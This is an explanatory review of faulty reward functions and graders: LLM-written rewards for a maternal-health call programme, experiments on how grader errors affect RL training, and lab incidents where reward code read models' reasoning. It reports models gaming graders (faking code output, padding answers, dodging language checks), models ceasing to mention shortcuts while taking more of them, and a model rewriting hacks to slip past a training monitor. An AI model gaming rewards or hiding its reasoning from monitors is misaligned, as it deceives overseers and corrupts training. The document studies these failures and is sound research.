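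Behari and colleagues tested 16 requests on simulated mothers, using the listening records of 7,668 real mothers. People had written the intended reward for each request. On a scale where 0 means calling mothers at random and 1 means training on the intended reward, the usual reward scored 0.57, Gemini's first attempt 0.87 and the full method 0.93.

A high score doesn't show that the code is right. For a request to favour women who don't own their phone, the rewards contained on average only 17% of the intended features, yet scored 0.97. In a similar case, Behari and colleagues suggest the model may have found features that correlate with the intended ones. Such a reward could go wrong in a region where the correlation doesn't hold.

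The intended rewards are open to question too. One request was to "slightly focus on the oldest" mothers while still prioritising all. The intended reward gives 2.1 for an engaged mother in the oldest group, 21 times the 0.1 it gives for any other. One generated reward gives 1.2 and 1, which is arguably closer to "slightly".

### Groups that the request never mentioned

When the number of calls is fixed, giving one group more calls leaves fewer for the others. Suppose workers can make ten calls a week and no mother is both older and low-income. Suppose also that a call adds an average of 0.3 weeks of engagement for an older mother and 0.2 for a low-income mother. Under the usual reward, all ten calls go to older mothers and add 3 weeks of engagement.

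Now suppose a health worker asks to prioritise low-income mothers, and a language model writes a reward that multiplies their engagement by some weight. At a weight of 1.4, a call to a low-income mother is worth 0.28, still less than the 0.3 for a call to an older mother, so nothing changes. At 1.6 it is worth 0.32, and all ten calls move to low-income mothers. They gain 2 weeks of engagement, older mothers lose 3, and the total falls by a third. The health worker didn't mention age and has no reason to check what happened to older mothers.

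Real mothers differ more than this, so the change is less abrupt, but Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) saw the same effect in *Balancing Act*. In one of their simulations, a request to favour low-income mothers reduced the benefit to highly educated ones. Even groups named in a request didn't always gain. When a request named two groups and Gemini chose the reward, the one that did worse ended up, on average, 5.3% below its level under the usual reward.

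Their remedy is to take the choice away from the language model. Gemini still writes the candidates, 20 for each request, but a separate program called the adjudicator picks the winner. It simulates each candidate, scores it on every part of the request and combines the scores by a rule that the user selects. In the example, suppose the worker now asks for help for both groups, and three candidates split the ten calls differently:

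| Calls to older / low-income mothers | Weeks gained by each group | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 3.0 / 0 | **3.0** | 0 | 0 |
| 5 / 5 | 1.5 / 1.0 | 2.5 | **1.5** | 1.0 |
| 4 / 6 | 1.2 / 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.44 | **1.2** |

Each rule picks a different candidate. The sum doesn't depend on how the benefit is divided, the minimum depends only on the benefit to the worse-off group, and the product is a compromise between the two. None of these rules is the correct one, but a health worker can discuss with colleagues which to use, which is hard to do when the choice is hidden in a weight of 1.6.

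The user can also add goals, such as leaving the distribution of benefit across other features unchanged. Verma and colleagues tested this in simulations of 2,100 mothers, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. They measured side effects by how much benefit moved, and how far, between the levels of features that the request didn't mention.

| Who chose the reward, and for what | Change for the named groups | Unintended shift |
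|---|---|---|
| Gemini, for the request | +6.8% | 0.302 |
| Gemini, also told to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Adjudicator, for the request | +13.1% | 0.316 |
| Adjudicator, also scoring shifts | +15.4% | 0.099 |

Telling Gemini to avoid side effects hardly reduced them and eliminated the gain for the named groups. Measuring the side effects and counting them when choosing a reward function cut them by two thirds. The gain for the named groups rose from 13.1% to 15.4%, though this increase may be due to chance. Protecting the total benefit limited its fall to 3.9% instead of 5.4%, but the named groups gained only 8.9%.

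The quality of the adjudicator's choice depends on the accuracy of its scores. Verma and colleagues prove that if every score is within a factor α of the truth, the chosen reward achieves at least α² of the best available result. With α = 0.9, the loss is at most 19%. When a language model rated the candidates from 1 to 5 in place of the simulation, and the adjudicator chose by the sum of these ratings, the worse-off of two named groups lost 6.5%. This was no better than letting Gemini choose.

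All of these percentages depend on the effect of a call, which Verma and colleagues generated artificially from age, income and education because live calls are so rare. The records do show how mothers behave without calls. The side effect results from having too few calls, but its size in the real programme could be quite different.

### Short code, simple faults

The published examples contain several faults, although the rewards fit on one line and faults should be easy to spot. Verma and colleagues print a prompt for a reward that focuses on young mothers, and Gemini's answer is `state * agent_feats[7]`. Feature 7 in that prompt's numbered list is having completed sixth to ninth grade, but in the list that Behari and colleagues used, it is being aged 10 to 20. The prompt also gives the number of features as 43 but lists only 19, so the printed example may mix two versions of the experiment.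 If the code ran with the printed list, it gave a reward only for engaging mothers who had completed sixth to ninth grade, regardless of age.

In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller language model to write reward functions. One version was asked to prefer young and elderly mothers, but it also added bonuses for little schooling and low income. A second version, trained to be more cautious when the examples conflict, dropped the income bonus but kept the one for schooling. Kim and colleagues attribute the added bonuses to accidental correlations in the training data.

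Both may have a bigger problem. The printed rewards have the form s + 3 × (age group) + …, where s is 1 for an engaged mother and 0 otherwise. The age bonus isn't multiplied by s, so a mother in the right group earns it whether or not she listens. A call can't change the bonus, so the planner would make the same calls without the request. The table may be shorthand for code that multiplies by s. But one of the rejected candidates that Verma and colleagues print has the same fault, since it gives every mother −1 whatever she does.

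### What has been deployed

ARMMAN uses restless bandits in practice. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) covers five years of its system, SAHELI, and reports lasting improvements in engagement and statistically significant improvements in health behaviour. But the deployed planner that Behari and colleagues describe has the fixed goal of maximising engagement. Behari and colleagues, Verma and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues ran their generated rewards only in simulation. *VORTEX* (2025) tests another method on 800 simulated mothers with 400 calls per round, enough for half of them. The experiments on side effects had enough calls for only a tenth, so favouring one group takes less away from the rest in *VORTEX*.

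Before any real use, Behari and colleagues expect field tests, approval from ethics boards, trials in Indian languages, and health experts who monitor the effect on each group and can intervene. They also limit the harm a bad reward could do by using the generated reward only to direct additional calls. Every mother would still get the recorded messages and could request a call. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) warns that health datasets are often small, which makes overfitting and reward hacking more likely.

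Recommender systems, which choose what users see on sites such as YouTube, are closer to deployment. In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026), language model agents design rewards for one. Simulators can't determine whether users are satisfied, so the designs are tested first on indirect measures computed from logs and then in a trial on real users, which takes days or weeks to produce results. *AutoLR* (2026) mentions an earlier system with several production launches at YouTube, though a launch can change many parts of a recommender besides its reward. In AutoLR, agents prepare the changes, engineers choose which ones to test on a share of users, and human reviewers decide whether a change reaches everyone. Such a trial can catch a reward that harms something the company measures. Like the health worker who asked only about income, the company can miss harm to anything else, such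 as a group of users that nobody thought to track.

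## Experiments on faulty graders used to train language models

Most graders for language models give one verdict on a whole answer, so they can fail only by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a right one (a false negative). This makes their faults easier to count than those in robot rewards, and several groups have tested how each kind affects training.

### From an answer to a reward

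In training with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each question, and a program's verdict on each one is the reward. Training then makes the answers that beat the average for that question more likely and the others less likely. In GRPO, the most common method, each answer counts in proportion to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

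If one of four answers passes, its advantage is +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. If all four pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Here is an invented grader for numerical answers:

```python
def grade(text, correct):
    found = re.search(r"Answer: (-?[\d.]+)$", text)
    if not found:
        return 0.0
    error = abs(float(found.group(1)) - correct)
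    score = 1.0 if error <= 0.01 * abs(correct) else 0.0
    return score - 0.001 * max(0, len(text.split()) - 300)
```

Suppose the question is how much a year's rent is on a flat that costs 1,250 a month, so the right answer is 15,000. The 1% tolerance accepts 14,900, which is a false positive. The format rule rejects "Answer: 15,000" because its pattern doesn't allow a comma, which is a false negative. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 for every word beyond 300, so a right answer of 1,300 words scores 0, the same as a short wrong one. Together, the tolerance and the length penalty can train a model to estimate, because a right answer of 500 words with careful working scores 0.8, while a quick estimate of 14,900 scores 1.0.

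Real graders have similar faults. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of them. Programs that compare mathematical answers with a key almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7 to 14% of right ones, mostly because of notation or formatting. Four configurations of widely used maths graders accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of rewritten but still correct answers. One grader accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

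Tests for computer programs tend to err by passing incorrect programs, because a few tests can't catch every mistake. Language models acting as judges also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. On one set of maths problems, a model judge passed 33.6% of the wrong answers and failed 16.2% of the right ones. Some model judges approve a reply that consists of a single colon.

### Tests that the correct solution fails

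When a language model writes tests, many of them can be wrong. Tests can also accept wrong fixes, and Rajan (2026) began with this problem in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, each with tests that a fix has to pass. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, write deliberately wrong fixes, and at least one passed the tests on 14 of 49 tasks.

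Rajan then had a model write extra tests for 11 weak tasks, so that the wrong fixes would fail, and ran each new test against the project's known correct fix. The correct fix failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, or 61.9%.

Rajan writes in the summary that a model judge alone misses these defects, but there is much less evidence for that part. In an earlier run without the check, a judge had approved 24 pairs, each consisting of a new test and a wrong fix that the test should catch. Rajan re-ran eight of them. In six, the correct fix failed the test. Of the other two tests, one worked as intended and one could not run as the model had written it. Most of the approved tests in this small sample were therefore bad, but nobody measured what share of bad tests a judge would miss, because the 65 defective tests in the main run never reached the judge.

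The six faults are ordinary misunderstandings. One test expected a function to turn HTML codes into special characters, when it does the reverse. Another expected a default value for a parameter that had none, and a third passed the same argument twice, which Python doesn't allow. According to Rajan, the judge reasoned correctly about what each test would check if it ran, but missed that the test didn't run or asserted the wrong thing.

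If a solution must pass every test, a single test that rejects correct solutions prevents them from earning the reward. Every answer then gets 0, so all advantages are zero and the task provides no training signal. Adding model-written tests to a lax suite can therefore replace false positives with false negatives. With the check in place and the model allowed to retry after a failure, Rajan's system counted 9 of the 11 tasks as repaired. That count relies on the judge's opinion that the new tests reject the wrong fixes.

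The 61.9% figure comes from 11 tasks in two Python projects, where each test had to fit into an existing file and catch a particular wrong fix, so it shouldn't be read as a defect rate for model-written graders in general. Newer models probably do better. But the figure is a good reason to run every generated test against a known solution, which takes little effort.

### Errors added on purpose

Studying how faulty verdicts affect training requires a task whose correct answers are always known, so *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The study trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) and OLMo3-7B (7 billion), and added one fault at a time to an exact grader. The table gives the percentage of new sums that each model got right on the first attempt. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got about 21% right and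 OLMo3-7B about 16%.

| Fault in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common way of setting out formulas | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
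| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors did limited damage because they leave right answers with a higher average reward. If a grader accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, a right answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, J is 0.7, so the grader still favours right answers, but less strongly than an exact grader would. When J is 0, the verdicts carry no information about whether an answer is right, and when J is below 0, the grader favours wrong answers.

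The 10% tolerance failed because, by about step 50, nearly all the models' wrong answers were close enough to be accepted. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so the models had no differences in reward to learn from, as happens when four attempts out of four pass.

The grader treated the two keywords identically, but they had very different effects because rewarding a word also rewarded whatever usually came with it. A model that begins with "Certainly" goes on to do the sum much as before, whereas one that writes "python" tends to produce some code, pretend to run it and make up the output.

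Egashira and colleagues measured this with the "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage an exact grader would have given to the answers containing the trigger. They trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With "reason step by", for instance, the model ended up repeating its instructions and got 2% of sums right. Common phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, and the model trained with "to the result" levelled off at 68%. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage, such as "let me verify", disappeared during training and did no harm.

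A low error rate at the start of training is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe. Egashira and colleagues also tested graders that accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. Such a grader accepts fewer wrong answers than the original, which allowed near misses on both sides, but training with it gave worse results, probably because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate.

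False negatives were much easier to overcome. When the grader rejected every answer in English, almost no correct answers received a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept to English but padded its answers with repeated words until the language detector no longer classified them as English. These unwanted habits allowed both models to learn to add after a delay, but the percentage of correct sums doesn't reveal them.

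When the grader accepted any answer within a certain length range, most models had difficulty exploiting the rule, and training only slowed down. The rule was easier to exploit when the range was around 300 tokens (word fragments), which was close to the answers' usual length.

These patterns held over three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model. But the same fault can affect models differently. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 never wrote "python", so the fault involving that word had no effect on it. The tolerance made it collapse at every setting except the smallest, one part in ten thousand. The model could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding close answers did not train it to improve.

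### Leaky tests in a real collection

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied faults that already existed in a published set of tests, rather than artificial ones such as injected keywords, and fixed the main analysis before seeing any data. The tests came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 tests per exercise. Before training, about 15% of the model's programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

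Zhang trained a small coding model (1.5 billion parameters) on 250 exercises, five times with the original tests as the grader and five times with the extra tests. The original tests, which were laxer, gave 8.37 percentage points more reward. On new exercises scored with the extra tests, the two groups differed by only 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74).

However, Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that about 48% were wrong, with an interval from 36 to 61%. The others failed for reasons such as faults in the extra tests. The share found to be wrong started at 69% and fell as the audit uncovered more of those faults, so even the stricter tests were not a reliable standard.

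The model also didn't learn to produce more of these errors. They accounted for part of the reward from the first steps, and that share didn't grow. Models without such training already made the same mistakes. The share didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either, although for one of them the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four points.

Caution is needed partly because the training raised scores so little. Held-out scores on MBPP rose by only 2.3 to 2.9 points with either set of tests. Zhang had decided in advance to treat any loss below 1.5 points as acceptable, but 1.5 points is more than half of that gain. In the experiment with sums, an exact grader raised scores by 65 points or more, so a faulty grader could have reduced the gain by far more points.

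### A grader that rewards padding

Many graders assess explanations as well as problems with one right answer, such as sums. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can score an explanation exactly. Access rules determine whether a software agent's action is allowed or blocked, based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. The model has to identify which features determined the outcome. There are 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, few enough for a program to work out every minimal set of features that determines the decision.

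The true score combines precision (how many of the named features mattered) with recall (how many of the features that mattered were named). One of the faulty graders checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. If three features decide a case and the model names eight, including those three, this grader gives full marks, but the true score is 0.55 because precision is 3/8 and recall is 1.

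A model with 4 billion parameters started at a true score of 0.731. Training on the exact score raised it to 0.871. Training on the faulty grader lowered it to 0.667 in one run and 0.639 in another, as the model named more and more features. In the first run, the faulty grader's own score on new cases was 0.940, so a developer who saw only that number would have thought the training had succeeded.

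A grader that checked only whether the model said "allow" or "block" soon gave every answer the same reward, so the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps. A grader with one access rule missing did no measurable harm (0.875 and 0.840), because it still ranked most explanations correctly. A judge based on Claude Haiku also did well in its single run (0.865).

Random grading errors did more harm than Arunkumar and colleagues imply when they say that noise "dilutes" learning. When the grader had a 15% chance of misreading each feature, the true score ended at 0.678 and 0.648, below the starting point and about as low as with the grader that rewarded padding. With ten features, a grader with that error rate misreads at least one feature in about 80% of explanations. The main difference from the padding case is that the noisy grader's own score also stayed low, so a developer would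 have seen that something was wrong.

The size of the damage from padding is uncertain. On the original setup, the faulty grader reduced performance by 0.218 compared with exact training. In ten runs with different software and settings, the reduction was between 0.017 and 0.096. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for why the original setup differed from the later runs, but none accounted for it.

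### The case for imperfect graders

Two papers with similar titles and the same first author are more reassuring. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on the MBPP exercises and reversed some of the test results at random. In the main experiment, they sometimes reversed all the results for every answer to a question. With Qwen3 8B, the score on new exercises stayed within 1 point of normal training when they did this 20% of the time (95% interval −2.9 to +1.8 points), and within about 2 points at 30%.

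Reversing a whole group is a mild kind of error. It turns every advantage A into −A, so if it happens with probability p, the average is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At a 20% error rate, the model still gets 60% of the normal push in the right direction. Errors in grading individual answers, which scramble the comparison within a group, did more damage. At a 10% error rate, the best scores were about 0.86, compared with 0.90 without errors, though these results come from just two runs each.

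These errors were also redrawn each time an exercise came up, so the experiment doesn't cover broken tests, which give the same wrong verdict every time. When the researchers replaced the tests with a model judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the rewards kept rising while the real score fell.

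The second paper, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), compares real model judges instead of adding errors. The judges score medical, legal and financial answers against lists of criteria. The trained models have 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and three leading models, too expensive to use during training, assess the results. A cheap judge, Gemma 4 26B, came within 1 point of the best judge on average and cut the estimated cost of grading by 98.8% compared with the expensive models.

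These results support using cheap judges more than they support tolerating wrong rewards. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the training results, so someone starting a new task could not have known to choose it. An even cheaper option lost 6.2 points on the full set of medical questions and captured less than half of the possible improvement there. One weak judge left the smallest model well below its starting point. The paper doesn't test whether a model can learn to exploit a judge's biases, and the leading models that assess the results may share those biases.

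### Whether random against systematic explains the disagreement

The experiments differ in almost everything, so their results are hard to compare directly:

| Study | Model size, in billions | Task | Errors | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | 1.5 to 32 | Sums | Added, random and systematic | From almost none to complete collapse |
| Zhang | 1 to 1.5 | Short programs | Already in the tests | About 0.2 points in the main model |
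| Arunkumar and colleagues | About 4 | Explaining access decisions | Added, random and systematic | From none to a loss of 0.23 on a scale of 1 |
| Plesner and colleagues, random errors | 4 to 9 | Short programs | Added at random, plus two model judges | About 2 points at 30% noise, 20 points with the weaker judge |
| Plesner and colleagues, cheap judges | 1.7 to 8 | Medical, legal and financial answers | Those of real model judges | 1 to 3 points on average for two cheap choices, collapse with some others |

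The obvious explanation is that random errors average out, unlike systematic ones. It accounts for the most striking contrast, which Egashira and colleagues found using the same models and the same arithmetic problems. Qwen lost 3 points when the grader accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but lost all its points when the grader accepted wrong answers containing the word "python".

But the results contradict this explanation for both systematic and random errors. Zhang's leaky tests accept the same wrong program every time, so their errors are entirely systematic, yet they did little harm. The missing access rule and the rejected formulas were also systematic and nearly harmless. Random errors, however, ruined the training on access decisions. Gupta and Joshi also report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had their rewards reversed at random, an error rate that a Qwen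 model tolerated well.

It matters more whether the model can learn to cause the error, as Gupta and Joshi also conclude. The model has to produce the necessary behaviour occasionally, or training has nothing to reinforce. The behaviour also has to earn reward on many questions. Beginning with "Certainly" works for every sum, and naming extra features works for every access decision. A wrong program that passes the tests for one exercise is useless for the next, which is probably why Zhang's model never developed a strategy from its errors.

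The behaviour also has to bring more reward than honest answers. When the grader accepted "python" only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, which makes sense because answering "python" then brings less reward than honest answers once a model gets more than half its sums right. At 80%, Qwen started to collapse but then recovered. These results suggest that a faulty grader is most dangerous on hard tasks, where honest answers are seldom rewarded.

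Exploits like these can also arise without a researcher planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained with a judge that tended to approve openings typical of careful reasoning. In the end, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, training on maths problems collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

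A developer can't count on the training data to reveal that a grader is accepting wrong answers. If a grader passes 70% of answers, perhaps 70% are right, or perhaps 50% are right and the grader accepted another 20% by mistake. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information available during training is not, in general, enough to detect these errors. Developers therefore need to check some of the answers separately from the grader.

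All of this evidence comes from fairly small models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of graders for long tasks with many actions, although language models now write thousands of these graders.

### Graders that share the model's habits

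A grader written or run by a language model may also inherit that model's tendencies. The clearest case is a model that grades itself. In the comparison of cheap judges, Qwen3 8B ended up worse than before when it was trained with itself as the judge. Yet its verdicts agreed with those of the leading models about as often as did those of Gemma 4 26B, one of the best judges (both scored around 0.76 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect). The paper doesn't establish the cause. Perhaps the model could easily produce whatever it mistakenly rated highly, but this is a guess based on a single pairing.

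Some methods have no answer key, so they treat a model's most common answer as the right one, which means they reward mistakes the model makes often. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which only 37% of the most common answers were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were correct. This is possible because most wrong answers differ from each other, so they don't match the most common answer and rightly earn no reward, even when that answer is also wrong. This protection disappears as training makes the answers more alike. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

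Models can also learn habits from examples. In one experiment in the review, researchers first trained six models on worked solutions, 1.2% of which cheated the grader. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their performance levelled off. The examples may have made the outcome worse, but the experiment had too few models to show whether they made cheating more common.

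A model might also be too lenient when judging its own mistakes. Zhang tested this with two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, in a separate, more exploratory part of the study. Each judged programs that had passed the lax tests, without running them. A judge's score is the probability that it rates a correct program above a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.89 on programs from the small coding model but 0.62 on its own, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro scored 0.79 and 0.64.

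Each model did about as badly on the other's programs as on its own, and telling DeepSeek that the code was its own made it, if anything, harsher on its own errors. The likelier explanation is that stronger models make mistakes that are harder for any judge to spot, rather than that each model has a blind spot for its own work. In that case, a judge from another company would be of limited help. Adding more judges may not help much either, as Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

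## Incidents and interviews from AI laboratories

AI companies have disclosed a few faults in the reward code for their own models. People wrote the faulty code in the oldest case, but it is unclear from the newer accounts whether a person or a model wrote it.

### A flipped sign

In 2019 a team at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue a text in a way people would like. Human raters compared samples, a neural network learned to predict their ratings, and its prediction r became the reward. To keep the text fluent, the code subtracted a penalty for drifting away from GPT-2's usual writing:

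reward = r − β × drift

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, report that they introduced a bug while reorganising their code, and that it reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole formula would give −r + β × drift, which rewards text unlike anything GPT-2 would write. The model should then have produced gibberish, which anyone would notice. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The likeliest reading is that the two reversals cancelled for the drift term and left

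reward = −r − β × drift

so training searched for fluent text that people would hate. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt.

The team was asleep while this happened and found out only when training had finished. The raters saw the samples but had no way to stop the run. Their honest low ratings probably made things worse, since the flipped sign turned each one into a higher reward. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving raters something like the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to halt the production line.

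### A penalty on the wrong text

Language models now usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs of cheating, so they have good reason to keep it out of the reward. It takes very little to let it in by mistake, as in this invented grader for programming tasks:

```python
def reward(reasoning, solution, tests_passed):
    text = reasoning + solution
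    penalty = 0.8 if shows_shortcut(text) else 0.0
    return tests_passed - penalty
```

The fault is in the second line, which should use only the solution. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 40% of the time and a shortcut always passes. Suppose also that the check recognises a shortcut easily when the model discusses it, but misses it in the finished code. The average rewards are then:

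| Behaviour | Check works on the solution | Check only catches the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, discussed in the reasoning | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shortcut, not discussed | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The model gets the most reward by being honest when the check works, but by taking the shortcut and not disclosing it when the check is faulty.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The measurements come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. They appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main ones. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% rarer, while solution features associated with it became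 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% figure counts words, not shortcuts. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as those features, then for every 100 at the start (89 discussed and 11 silent) there were 126 at the end (80 discussed and 46 silent). Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while discussed ones fell by only a tenth. Anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have concluded that cheating had more than halved, when it had probably increased.

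Google also looked at a comparable run after the reasoning had become invisible to the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking in the first one. It's less clear that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since the passage Cheng quotes doesn't include the rate of hacking for the second run, and models often find more shortcuts as training goes on. The passage also omits who wrote the code and how Google noticed the fault.

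### The same leak at two other companies

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, discloses a technical error that gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. These episodes involved operating graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and maths tasks. In some of them, a preference model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer, also had access to the reasoning. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

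Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it's plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, a model has to carry out a side task without revealing it. In attempts with long written reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also much more capable in general, so the increase may have nothing to do with the error.

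Before training, Anthropic examined environments for possible reward hacks and for mismatches between instructions and rewards. This found many problems but not all, and Anthropic hasn't measured how many it misses. During training, a monitor checked the episodes. In a trial on known reward hacks, its main component detected about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. The hacks it missed included doing only the part of a task that earns marks, and stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader accepts it. When Mythos Preview rewrote detectable hacks to look innocent, with up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of them no longer reached the alarm level.

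These checks mostly look for cheating by the model. An episode in which reward code reads the reasoning can look normal, which may be why the error lasted through three models. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person or a model wrote the faulty code. Mythos Preview is unlikely to have written it, even though Anthropic uses it heavily for programming, because the error was already there when Anthropic trained the earlier models.

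In its critique *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research notes that an earlier, separate error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The group speculates that such errors happen because many teams build environments in parallel, any of them can make the mistake, and nobody is responsible for ruling it out. It estimates that a few hours of work would have been enough to notice the larger error.

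That estimate is plausible for the larger error. If 8% of samples are faulty, a person who inspects the exact input to the reward code in 100 random samples has a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one faulty sample. If only 0.01% are faulty, the chance falls to 1%, and the person would have to inspect about 30,000 samples to raise it to 95%. The person also has to know that the input shouldn't include the reasoning, and Redwood Research suspects that miscommunication about this played a part.

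OpenAI found a similar fault by building a system that detects when reasoning has influenced training and running it over past training runs. In some of those runs, language models acting as graders could read the reasoning of the model they were scoring. Redwood Research assessed OpenAI's account in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. The review doesn't identify who set up the graders.

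OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. Graders gave similar scores with and without the reasoning, and a measure of how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also retrained a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and got the same result on that measure. Redwood Research mostly agrees, and says the evidence removes about 80% of the concern the error raised.

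The remaining 20% is about rare events. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. That is 1.5 in every 100,000 attempts (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The average scores would hardly change, but in a very long training run the model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish. That depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI keeps confidential.

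The Google and OpenAI results are compatible. At Google, the penalty depended on mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning, so changing the reasoning directly changed the reward. OpenAI's graders had access to the reasoning but apparently made little use of it. A leak therefore matters to the extent that the leaked text changes the score, which researchers can measure by altering the text and rescoring the same attempt.

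### What people who build environments report

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people, nine in calls and nine in writing, about the ordinary production of training environments rather than single incidents. The interviewees work at start-ups that sell these environments, at newer AI companies and at the leading laboratories. The quality they most consistently wanted in an environment was resistance to reward hacking, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". For example, a model that is supposed to fix a program might look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Barber and Denain report that interviewees still put resistance to reward hacking first, although models had become less prone to exploiting such gaps over the previous year.

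Quality control also limits production. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, but Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a faulty task can waste more money than it cost to buy. Many vendors pay contractors to write tasks, and one researcher asked about these contractors, "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?" A laboratory that pays for human-written graders may unknowingly get ones written by language models.

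The interviewees want a model to solve a new task at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, because a task that is never solved may be impossible. This common filter removes graders that reject everything, but it can keep an impossible task whose grader accepts a certain trick, a weakness the interviewees don't mention. If a model finds the trick in 3 of 128 attempts, the pass rate is 2.3%, so the task looks hard but useful even though all of its reward goes to the trick.

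Faults can also spread between companies. Vendors sell many environments to several laboratories at once, and two founders put the price of exclusive use at four to five times the non-exclusive price. If a shared environment has a faulty grader, competing models trained in it can learn the same bad habit.

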